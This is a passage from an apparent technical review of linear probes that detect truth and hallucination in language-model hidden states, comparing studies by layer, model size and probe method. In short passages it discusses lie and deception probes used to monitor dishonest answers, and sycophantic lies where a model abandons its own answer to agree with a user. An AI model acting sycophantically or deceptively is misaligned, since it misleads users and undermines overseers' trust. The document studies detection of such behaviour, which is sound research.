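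The artificial language also has no negation. The small model detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together, as the polarity-dependent coordinate did in the Australian example. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is true even though it pairs a city with the wrong role. To arrive at a general truth direction, a model would also have to combine that mismatch with the word "not".

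## Correct and hallucinated answers: a shift between two averages

Hallucination research starts from questions, so it most naturally studies what models write in reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) let models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and compared how well probes could read correctness at different tokens. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, and probes that read those tokens were clearly better at detecting errors. For example, if a model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the south-east coast," the exact answer is "Sydney", but by the last token the model is finishing a remark about the coast.

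Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset worked on another only when both tasks needed similar skills. They concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one universal way. They also found that a probe can use hidden states to identify the right answer to a question that the model keeps answering wrongly.

Two studies from 2026 measured the shape of the signal more exactly, and both report that it is mostly a mean shift between correct and incorrect answers. Both used answers from a dataset instead of the model's own, which greatly affects what the results mean.

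### How much one direction captures

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim tested probes on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, which contain factual and hallucinated conversational replies. The models read each reply, and the probes used the models' activations at the last token. The table shows each probe's AUROC, averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

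| What the probe uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Both averages and a smoothed estimate of the covariance | 0.920 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression with strong regularisation | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Regularisation here is a penalty on large weights, which discourages a probe from fitting coincidences in its training data. Answer length alone never gave a score above 0.610, so the probes were not just separating long replies from short ones. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of the best logistic regression in every combination, so allowing a curved boundary made almost no difference.

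The collapse to 0.499 looks like the most striking evidence that the signal is a single direction, but it would happen with any data. Once the mean shift is gone, both classes have the same average. Take a logistic regression whose weights are all zero and whose constant b matches the share p of hallucinated examples. The slope of its loss with respect to the weights is

Σᵢ (p − yᵢ) hᵢ = n₁ (μ − μ₁)

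where n₁ is the number of hallucinated examples, μ₁ their average hidden state and μ the average of all the examples. When both classes share one average, the slope is zero. The loss has no other low points, so zero weights are the best the probe can do, however many dimensions the signal originally occupied. The result shows only that no linear probe can work after the edit. The comparison between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative, because nothing guarantees it in advance.

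Most of that gap comes from the covariance matrix Σ, which the mean shift δ does not account for. Marks and Tegmark's probe for a single dataset corrects for it by using the direction Σ⁻¹δ, but Σ is hard to estimate. With about 4,000 coordinates, it has about eight million distinct entries. TruthfulQA has 4,135 answers, and four fifths of them are available for training in each round. That is fewer examples than coordinates, so the matrix estimated from them has no inverse.

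Shrinkage gets around this by mixing the measured covariance S with a much simpler matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ) S + λ v I

Here v is the average variance of a coordinate, I is the identity matrix, and λ lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with four points, the true points were (3, 2) and (−1, −2), the false ones were (1, 2) and (−3, −2), and the mean shift was (2, 0). Within each class the two coordinates change by the same amount, so all four entries of S are 4 and S has no inverse. With shrinkage, the corrected direction is (1, −(1 − λ)). At λ = 1 this is the direction of the mean shift. At λ = 0.1 it is (1, −0.9), which gives the true points scores of 1.2 and 0.8 and the false ones −0.8 and −1.2.

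The shrinkage method raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the best probe (0.086 of 0.118). The method uses only two averages and one shared covariance matrix, so most of the best probe's gain over the mean shift comes from cancelling variation unrelated to correctness. Lee, Seo and Lim leave open whether the remaining 0.032 reflects a departure from bell-shaped distributions or a side effect of regularisation.

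The mean shift still seems to be a better direction than the logistic regression one for changing what a model does. A pilot with Qwen2.5-7B moved hidden states towards or away from the hallucinated average and measured how often the model gave the correct TruthfulQA option the highest probability. That rate differed by 5.8 percentage points between the largest shifts in each direction. Ten random directions produced no trend, and the logistic regression direction had a weaker, irregular effect. Marks and Tegmark found the same contrast between the mean shift and logistic regression with true and false statements.

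### Two averages in a small subspace

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models, mostly on TruthfulQA. They used partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions one at a time. The first is the direction that varies most closely with the labels, which is the mean shift when there are two classes. PLS then subtracts what that direction predicts about the other coordinates and searches the remainder for the next direction.

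In every model, the AUROC peaked with two to eight of these directions and then declined. Qwen2-7B's AUROC rose from 0.828 with one direction to 0.896 with five, then fell to 0.843 with 32. GPT-2, the smallest model, peaked at 0.758 with three and fell to 0.621 with 32. Cho and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that correctness occupies few dimensions and that the others add noise.

Inside this subspace, they replaced the trained probe with a comparison of distances:

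conf(x) = e^(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (e^(−‖x − μ_c‖) + e^(−‖x − μ_i‖))

Here μ_c is the average for correct answers and μ_i is the average for incorrect ones. The result exceeds 0.5 when x is closer to the correct average, so the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the two. This rule came within 0.02 of a trained probe in the nine models compared. Giving each class two or three averages instead of one lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.024 on Qwen2-7B, which suggests that each class forms a single cluster. The rule also needs few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC with all the data.

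The shift was visible without PLS. In the full residual stream, the difference between the averages scored from 0.72 to 0.91, and PLS added 0.057 on average. This holds only after rescaling each coordinate to the same spread. On GPT-2's unscaled hidden states, the difference scored 0.469 because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it.

### Do a few dimensions suffice?

Lee, Seo and Lim also tested PLS, partly as a check on the two-dimensional truth subspace of Bürger and colleagues. PLS scored 0.910 with two components and 0.941 with five, both below the 0.952 of a regularised probe on all dimensions. Lee and colleagues conclude that reducing to a few dimensions discards useful signal, while Cho and colleagues conclude that keeping more than a few adds noise.

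Their setups differ in ways that could produce both results. Lee, Seo and Lim had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples per dataset, while Cho and colleagues had between 640 and 1,280. Lee, Seo and Lim also penalized large weights a hundred times more strongly. In their own comparison, a small subspace did better with up to 200 labels and worse with 500 or more. The data splits may also matter. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question in the same split. Lee, Seo and Lim balanced their splits by label, which by itself would allow similar answers to one question to appear in both training and test data, and a probe with thousands of weights could exploit that overlap.

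Even Cho and colleagues' results do not clearly favour a small subspace. Their main probe, which they define on the whole hidden state, scored 0.94 on Qwen2-7B, while the highest score in the PLS comparison was 0.896. However, the two runs may differ in other settings.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using 15,090 annotated responses and four models. A probe on all dimensions with a default penalty reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.786–0.851 on new responses. Reducing the hidden states to 512 dimensions raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.879–0.894, and keeping all dimensions but tuning the penalty raised it to 0.886–0.900. The two remedies work about equally well, so a probe that improves when it loses dimensions may only have needed a stronger penalty.

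The number of PLS components can also exceed the number of dimensions that correctness occupies. In the example with four points, truth moves the hidden state only along (1, 0). The first PLS component is that direction, and it scores the true points 3 and −1 and the false ones 1 and −3. After PLS subtracts what these scores predict, the second coordinate is −0.4 and −1.2 for the true points and 1.2 and 0.4 for the false ones, so the second component separates the classes perfectly. PLS needs this second component to cancel the unrelated feature, even though truth occupies only one dimension. In effect, PLS corrects for covariance one step at a time, so it is unsurprising that further covariance corrections add little after PLS.

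Another experiment by Cho and colleagues supports this reading. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a set of k directions such that swapping the values of a correct and an incorrect example along them flips a prediction. In five models, the AUROC peaked at between one and five directions, which they present as an upper bound on the number of causal dimensions. But a single direction was nearly enough, coming within 0.011 of the peak in every model. On Qwen2-7B, one direction found this way scored 0.909, against 0.828 for the first PLS component, so the mean shift is not the best direction for classification.

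The word "causal" needs qualifying here too, because Cho and colleagues ran this search on stored hidden states and flipped the prediction of a classifier trained on them. The language model did not run, so the bound of five does not measure how many dimensions it uses when it writes an answer.

Their erasure experiments have a similar limit. Removing the direction that an adversarial method selected lowered the scores for five models to between 0.48 and 0.51. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that removing one direction is in theory always enough when there are two classes. But after 32 rounds of iterative null-space projection, a new probe still scored 0.75 on Qwen2-7B. The four-point example shows how both results are possible. Removing the mean shift leaves only the second coordinate, which is 2 and −2 in both classes. Removing the logistic regression direction (1, −1) leaves the classes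 with different averages, and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.75. The number of directions an experimenter has to remove therefore depends on which ones the method picks.

Cho and colleagues steered the running model by adding the probe's direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at one end of the steering range and 52% at the other. Random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than a percentage point. In five other models, the error rate also shifted as expected, by 2.8 to 10.0 points. An automatic rule graded the answers by whether they shared more words with the correct or the incorrect reference answers, so some of the change may be in wording. Still, a direction learned from answers the model read had some influence on the answers it wrote.

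### Where probes beat the model's stated confidence

A probe would add little if asking the model were enough to identify wrong answers. Cho and colleagues compared their distance rule with P(True), the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table gives the AUROC of both methods for Qwen2-7B.

| Dataset | P(True) | Distance to the two averages |
|---|---|---|
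| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Asking the model works about as well as reading its hidden states on standard questions, but no better than guessing on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues explain that the model asserts these misconceptions confidently, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct.

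The gap could mean that the hidden states represent a misconception as false while the model endorses it. But the probe was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, so it may instead have learned what the misconceptions in that dataset look like. For example, when the question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the misconception is that you will develop arthritis, and the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. A probe could get many such questions right by favouring the less dramatic answer. Cho and colleagues checked for cues of style by adding openings such as "To be precise" to each answer, and the probe still scored 0.926 on new questions. This rules out some superficial cues, but not patterns in the content of the answers, which the openings left unchanged.

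### Hallucinations that no model produced

In these probing experiments, the models read questions paired with answers from a dataset, and the label "hallucinated" describes those answers, not anything the models generated. For a model, reading a question and a supplied answer is much like reading a statement. These hallucination probes are therefore close to truth probes, except where the label depends on a source document rather than on facts about the world.

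Some of the data used to study hallucination could also be used to study truth. For *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan built paired items in which "The capital of France is" continues with either "Paris" or "Berlin". Marks and Tegmark could have used the same sentences to look for a truth direction. Aiersilan also used FEVER, a dataset of claims marked as supported or refuted. Across four datasets and three models, linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000. Since truth probes are also linear, the success of linear probes on such data is closer to a replication than to a discovery about a second phenomenon.

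Cho and colleagues describe using supplied answers as standard in this line of work and cite Orgad and colleagues as a precedent. But Orgad and colleagues probed answers that the models had generated. Their less tidy finding, that there are several partly separate signals, comes from this harder setting.

Supplied pairs also make a clean mean shift more likely. Suppose a hidden state is q + c·t, where q depends on the question, t is a correctness direction, and c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. If every question appears once with each kind of answer, q cancels and the difference between the averages is exactly 2t. If a model answers each question once, the correct and incorrect answers belong to different questions, and the difference becomes

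2t + (q̄_right − q̄_wrong)

The extra term is the difference between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. A probe trained on the model's own answers may therefore detect difficult questions as well as incorrect answers, and its direction can differ greatly from t even if t has not changed.

The same design puts competing methods at a disadvantage. Aiersilan compared the probes with detectors that sample several new answers to a question and measure how much those answers disagree. None of the detectors exceeded 0.541. They don't use the supplied answer, so a question gets essentially the same score whether that answer is right or wrong. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch and expects sampling methods to do better on answers the model generates.

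High scores on HaluEval, a popular dataset, may reflect something simpler than truth. HaluEval gives the model a passage, a question and an answer, and a language model wrote the incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues report that a probe on the smallest GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval but only 0.579 on SciQ. In Aiersilan's experiments, the spread of attention in the first layer separated correct from incorrect HaluEval answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941. A first layer can do little more than match words, so word overlap between the answer and the passage probably largely explains the high scores.

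### Reading another model's mistakes

If hallucination probes depend on something private to the model that makes the error, such as its uncertainty while writing, they should fail on text from a different model. Two studies tested probes on such text with an observer, a model that reads finished text it did not write.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, had a language model replace one sentence in each news summary, either with a sentence the article supports or with one that contains an invented detail. Observer models from Google's Gemma-2 family read the article and the summary, and a linear probe read their activations at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that are flagged, was 0.99 on one news dataset and 0.97 on another. The score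 fell only slightly when the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

The direction it found may track novelty more than falsehood. On ordinary text, the passages the probe rated least like hallucinations were full of repetition. O'Neill and colleagues also added the direction while Gemma-2-2B wrote summaries. At one extreme, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At the other, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% were repetitive. Repetitive summaries have less room for invented content, so the intervention did not isolate faithfulness to the source.

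Invented details are always new, so the news data cannot separate "unsupported" from "new". O'Neill and colleagues also built short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a man who has been bald for years going for a haircut. A probe trained on these stories scored 0.75, while flagging every story would score 0.67 if the two classes are equally common. The observers represent contradictions to some extent, but much less clearly than invented details. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that errors written on request may contain patterns that natural errors lack.

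Rathmayr and colleagues study natural errors. They use RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six models wrote from supplied documents and that people checked for unsupported passages. Their probe averages the hidden states of an observer model over the whole response. They trained one probe per observer on responses from all six models, and these probes reached AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, though they tried only one wording of the question.

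Some of the best probe's score comes from differences between the models that wrote the responses. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe can score better by recognising which model wrote a response. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.857 when it was calculated separately for each model's responses and then averaged. Response length explains less of the score, since the AUROC fell only to 0.881 when comparing responses of similar length.

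The observer's probe detects most of these errors even though the observer has no access to the writer's uncertainty. When a text should follow a source, the information needed to detect errors is largely in the source and the text. This fits the view that hallucination probes in this setting evaluate the text rather than detect a state specific to hallucinating. It doesn't settle whether the same is true for questions without a source, where the observer would have to know the answer itself. Rathmayr and colleagues also did not train a probe on the writers' own hidden states, so their results can't show whether those states contain additional information.

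### The model's own answers

A transformer's hidden state at a token depends on that token and the ones before it, whoever wrote them. Feeding a model's own answer back to it after the same prompt therefore reproduces the hidden states it had when generating the answer, apart from rounding. Supplied answers and a model's own answers differ in which answers end up in the data. The model's own answers are probable under the model, while a dataset can include mistakes the model would never make. A probe that tracks how probable an answer is under the model could therefore do very well on supplied pairs and poorly on the model's own answers.

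Results so far show large drops in performance on text the model generated. Azaria and Mitchell's earlier classifier lost accuracy on sentences the model wrote. In a pilot by Lee, Seo and Lim with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe for supplied answers scored 0.943. When they applied the mean shift from supplied answers to 817 answers the model had generated, 370 of them hallucinated, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The cosine between the mean shifts for supplied and generated answers was −0.095.

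This weakens the idea that the TruthfulQA direction marks misconceptions as false, because such a direction should also flag a misconception when the model writes it. The hidden states may still contain information about correctness. The pilot tests an existing direction and reports no new probe trained on the generated answers, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on such answers do work. The low cosine could also come from the difference between easy and hard questions, or from free answers ending differently from supplied ones.

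Cho and colleagues tried to grade 300 free answers automatically but reported no score because their two grading methods often disagreed. They then used multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, where the model answers with a letter that can be graded exactly. The distance rule scored 0.957 on supplied answers, and the same subspace scored 0.688 on Qwen2-7B's own choices. A single letter has no style that could reveal whether it is correct, so some of what the probe learned from supplied answers does apply to the model's own mistakes. The 27-point drop suggests that much of it does not, or that the model's own mistakes are the hardest to detect from its hidden states.

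## Which layers carry the signal

Most of the probes described so far read a single layer near the middle of the model, where both lines of research find the clearest signal. These middle layers cover a wide range of depths, and the best layer changes with the task, the prompt and the rule for choosing it. The shared location would fit a single internal property that the model computes at a certain depth, but this variation weakens that interpretation.

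### Recalling a fact and working out a sum

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe at each layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models only read the statements, and the probes used the hidden state at the final token, a full stop. The nine tasks differ in how much work it takes to judge a statement. Six use the same kind of city facts, so gaps in the model's knowledge should not explain differences among them. The table describes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

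| Task | Example | How well a probe separates true from false |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| One fact, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
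| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Only late, and imperfectly (AUROC 0.82 at layer 25) |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Only late, and imperfectly |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Poorly at layer 12 (about 0.65), well at layer 25 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Only late, and less well |
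| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Only late, and worst of the three sums |

The two-city count behaves like the two-fact task, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in France without counting. With three cities, the score falls most of the way to its level for five, so the difficulty seems to come from having to count at all. But the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length contributes.

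Harder tasks also produce directions that transfer badly. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city count scored 0.57 on the five-city count, while a probe trained on the five-city count scored 0.82, so the layer does encode the information for the harder task, but along a different direction.

### The early-layer trap

The probes that Poulis and colleagues tested worked on plain city sentences at every layer from 4 onwards, but they handled negated sentences well only from the middle layers on. At layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false negated sentence above the true ones.

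Bürger and colleagues described two directions that account for this, a general truth direction, t_G, and a direction, t_P, that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

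These figures roughly predict the reversal, which occurs when t_P is longer than t_G. If explained variance approximates squared length, probes should label negated sentences backwards at layer 7 and stop doing so at about layer 12.

An early probe with an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences must be reading the association between city and country. Poulis and colleagues' conclusion that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity is slightly off, because a probe that only detected the word "not" would give all negated sentences much the same score, for an AUROC near 0.5. The model has probably linked Paris with France by layer 4 but combines that link with "not" only several layers later. That would also explain why a probe trained on negated sentences does well early on, since it can use the same link with the sign reversed.

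Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the computation rather than a universal property of truth directions. The geometry is correct for that layer, but the same analysis would have found mostly association between city and country a few layers earlier, and mostly general truth a few layers later. For the four easiest tasks, directions from late layers also resemble one another much more than directions from early layers do. This convergence is weaker for sums and longer counts.

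### Asking the model to judge the statement

The experiments so far did not ask the model whether the statement was true. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the hidden state at the colon. For the three simplest city tasks, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Different wordings of the request to judge the statement gave similar directions.

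The request also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks without the request and 1.00 with it. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly without the request but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting. However, with the request, some tasks became separable at later layers, especially the two-city count, and the best score was sometimes lower.

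Adding the request also moves the probe from the full stop that ends the statement to a later token. Changing the colon to a full stop made little difference. Dropping the word "Answer" but keeping the question brought the direction back close to the original. Much of the change therefore depends on reading a position where the model is about to reply.

Transfer seems to improve only when the prompt both asks for a judgement and provides a place to give it. Poulis and colleagues tested two control prompts that kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." The direction still moved, though less, and transfer did not improve. Lie probes that use a follow-up question also read the position where the model is about to answer, so their best layer may differ from that of a probe on the statement itself.

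### How deep is the middle?

The table below lists the layers selected in studies of hallucination probes and lie probes, giving each layer's depth as a share of the model's total layers. Some figures are approximate because studies number layers differently.

| Study and model | What the probe separates | Basis for choosing the layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell, LLAMA2-7b | True and false statements | Accuracy on new topics | 50% |
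| Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b | True and false statements | Accuracy on new topics | 63% (88% for the model's own sentences) |
| Marks and Tegmark, LLaMA-2-13B | True and false statements | Effect of copying hidden states | About 40% |
| Vicidomini, Qwen2.5-1.5B | True and false statements | AUROC | About 60% |
| Bao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | True and false statements | Variance ratio | 41% and about 42% |
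| Ying and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Several kinds of truth | Transfer between them | About 42% |
| von Klinski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, one truth probe | True and false statements | Earliest layer with the top validation score | 24% |
| von Klinski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, nine lie and deception probes | Honest and dishonest answers | Same rule for seven, role-play lies for two | 26–46% |
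| Lee, Seo and Lim, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct and hallucinated answers | AUROC | 38–44% |
| Lee, Seo and Lim, Mistral-7B | Correct and hallucinated answers | AUROC | 44–50% |
| Lee, Seo and Lim, Qwen2.5-7B | Correct and hallucinated answers | AUROC | 64% |
| Cho and colleagues, eight newer models | Correct and incorrect answers | AUROC | 46–75% |
| Cho and colleagues, three GPT-2 models | Correct and incorrect answers | AUROC | 100% |

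*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently Llama models represent truth across negation, logical combinations and questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of truth ranging from definitions to facts about fictional worlds.

The best layers range from 24% to 75% of the way through the model, excluding GPT-2 and the model-written sentences. "Middle layers" therefore rules out little more than the first few and last few layers. Share of depth may also be the wrong unit, since a quarter of an 80-layer model is 20 layers, while half of a 32-layer model is 16.

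Truth probes and hallucination probes are not clearly separated within this range. For Llama-3.1-8B, the truth probe's layer, at 41% of the model's depth, falls within the 38–44% that Lee, Seo and Lim found for hallucinations. Yet two hallucination studies found different best layers for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA. Lee, Seo and Lim found that the best layer was halfway through the base model, while Cho and colleagues found that it was three quarters of the way through the chat version.

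A gap that large is less surprising because AUROC varies little between layers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports average AUROCs of 0.910 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.941 at the middle, 0.934 at three quarters and 0.918 at the last layer. Picking the best layer separately for each model and dataset gave 0.952. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93, so a small change in the data could easily move the maximum by a few layers. Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, barely more than the best single layer.

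### Why the signal rises and falls

A fairly direct explanation for the rise is that the last token has to collect information from the rest of the statement, and the model has to recall the relevant fact and apply words such as "not". Among the nine tasks, those with more steps became separable in later layers, which supports this explanation. On this account, many probes peak in the middle layers partly because their datasets mostly require recall rather than calculation. Probes trained on a hallucination benchmark made of sums should peak later.

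The decline is harder to explain. The last layers may replace information about the statement with preparation for the next word. Cho and colleagues found that probes worked best at layer 23 of Mistral-7B, and that the hidden states then spread from about 25 dimensions at layer 25 to more than 80 at layers 30 to 32. They attribute the spread to preparation for output, but this evidence shows only that the spread coincides with the decline in one model. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence that true and false statements separate in the early and middle layers, and that the direction separating them turns in later layers when the prompt tells the model to lie.

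The probe's direction can also become more stable from layer to layer as its accuracy declines. Cho and colleagues compared probe weights between layers and found an average similarity of 0.81 within the last 30% of the depth, against 0.58 in the middle 40%. In six of their eight newer models the best layer comes before the last 30%, although they describe that range as the place where the signal becomes available to a linear probe.

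GPT-2 does not fit the pattern, since its best layer was the last one in all three sizes. Cho and colleagues' claim that the best layer moves earlier as models grow rests on the contrast with GPT-2. Among the newer models, the best layer is 46% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model, 75% through both 7-billion models and 69% through the 14-billion one. The GPT-2 models are also the only ones in their study without chat training, but that is unlikely to be the cause. The base models of Lee, Seo and Lim peak well before the end, and Ying and colleagues found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of every model they compared. GPT-2 is not simply too shallow either, since the largest version tested has 36 layers. These weaker models may still be computing the answer at their last layer, but none of these experiments tests that.

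Two different properties could both peak in the middle layers, because a model has to compute either one from the whole sentence, and preparation for output could obscure both.

### Choosing a layer by score or by transfer

A layer that is best for one dataset can be a poor choice for another. Von Klinski and colleagues normally take the earliest layer at which a probe reaches its top score on held-out examples from its own training set. Many layers tie for the top score on easy data, so this rule could select a layer near 4 for the plain city sentences of Poulis and colleagues, where the probe fails on negation.

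Something similar happened with two deception probes for the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, where the rule picked layers 4 and 5, counted from 0. One of these probes is trained on true facts labeled only by the instruction that precedes them, and early layers can probably carry that information. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers that did best on a separate set of role-play lies, which moved the two probes to layers 22 and 36. The first probe's score for separating honest answers from false ones given in a role rose from 0.645 to 0.862. The second probe's score fell from 0.470 to 0.196, so the later layer gave a stronger signal with the wrong sign.

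Bao and colleagues chose layers without training a probe. They used the ratio of the variance between the two classes to the variance within them, which Poulis and colleagues write as

R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states for true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within each class. The result depends on which sentences go in. Take the earlier example about Australia's capital, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and add an unrelated variance of 1 to each class. The affirmative sentences alone have averages of (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so R = 10/2 = 5. With the negated sentences included, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and t_P adds 4 to the variance within each class, so R = 2/10 = 0.2. Plain sentences would make this layer look excellent, while a mixture would warn against it.

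Bao and colleagues used mixtures of affirmative, negated and combined statements. The ratio peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in the older Llama-2-7B only translation sentences produced a clear peak. Poulis and colleagues calculated the ratio for their nine tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

Ying and colleagues chose the layer by training probes on one kind of truth and testing how well they transferred to the others. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they compared every fifth layer. Layer 33 gave the best transfer, and it was also the layer that Bao and colleagues identified with the variance ratio in the closely related Llama-3.1-70B. But for transfer between these statements and sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, most models had two peaks, one in the middle layers and another near the end.

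## Model size and capability

Researchers studying hallucination probes and those studying lie probes also both find a clearer signal in larger or more capable models. This agreement is hard to interpret, because a probe can score higher just because the model knows more, even if its hidden states don't represent truth any more clearly.

### How knowledge inflates a score

Suppose a probe reads a model's beliefs perfectly, and an experimenter scores it against the facts. A small model knows 70% of the facts and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. The probe's accuracy is

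0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

A larger model knows 95% of the facts, so the same perfect probe scores

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

The score rises from 85% to 97.5% with no change in the geometry of the hidden states. The same effect can hide a decline in the probe's accuracy on known facts. If the probe classified only 87% of them correctly in the larger model, it would still score about 85%, the same as the perfect probe in the smaller one.

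The remedy is to keep only facts that each model knows. Cooney and colleagues did this for every model they tested, dropping any question that the model got wrong under a neutral prompt. This left weaker models with a different and probably easier set of questions. Marks and Tegmark instead chose very easy facts. Bao and colleagues trained and tested on the same facts in different wording, so both sets contain the same gaps in knowledge. Cho and colleagues used the labels of their question datasets without checking what each model knew, so the confound may affect their comparison across sizes.

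### Truth and hallucination probes across sizes

In 2023 Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They plotted each model's hidden states for sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7-billion model, the hidden states clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true sentences separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. The two directions agreed only in the 70-billion model.

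A feature that represents whether the first number is larger would produce the pattern in the 13-billion-parameter model, because when the first number is larger, "larger than" sentences are true and "smaller than" sentences are false. This resembles the reversal that "not" causes in sentences about cities. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the model separates true from false in both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. But the directions for city sentences and their negations also change from opposed to aligned across the layers of the same model, so some of the difference between model sizes may reflect how far each model's computation had progressed at the plotted layer.

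Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on eight Llama models, training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and testing them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Models (base and chat versions) | Topics on which probes handled negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
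| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negation because of the model, not the probing method. To check that probes do not create the direction themselves, they also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes on one topic scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights.

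Size alone does not explain the results in the table, since the newer 8-billion-parameter model does as well as the older 13-billion-parameter one. Missing knowledge doesn't explain them well either, because it pulls an AUROC towards 0.5 but does not reverse the ranking. The choice of layer is a more serious concern. The variance ratio was little help in choosing a layer for Llama-2-7B, and probes at early layers tend to get negated sentences backwards, so a different layer might have worked for some topics in the weakest model. An AUROC just above 0.5 is also a low standard for success.

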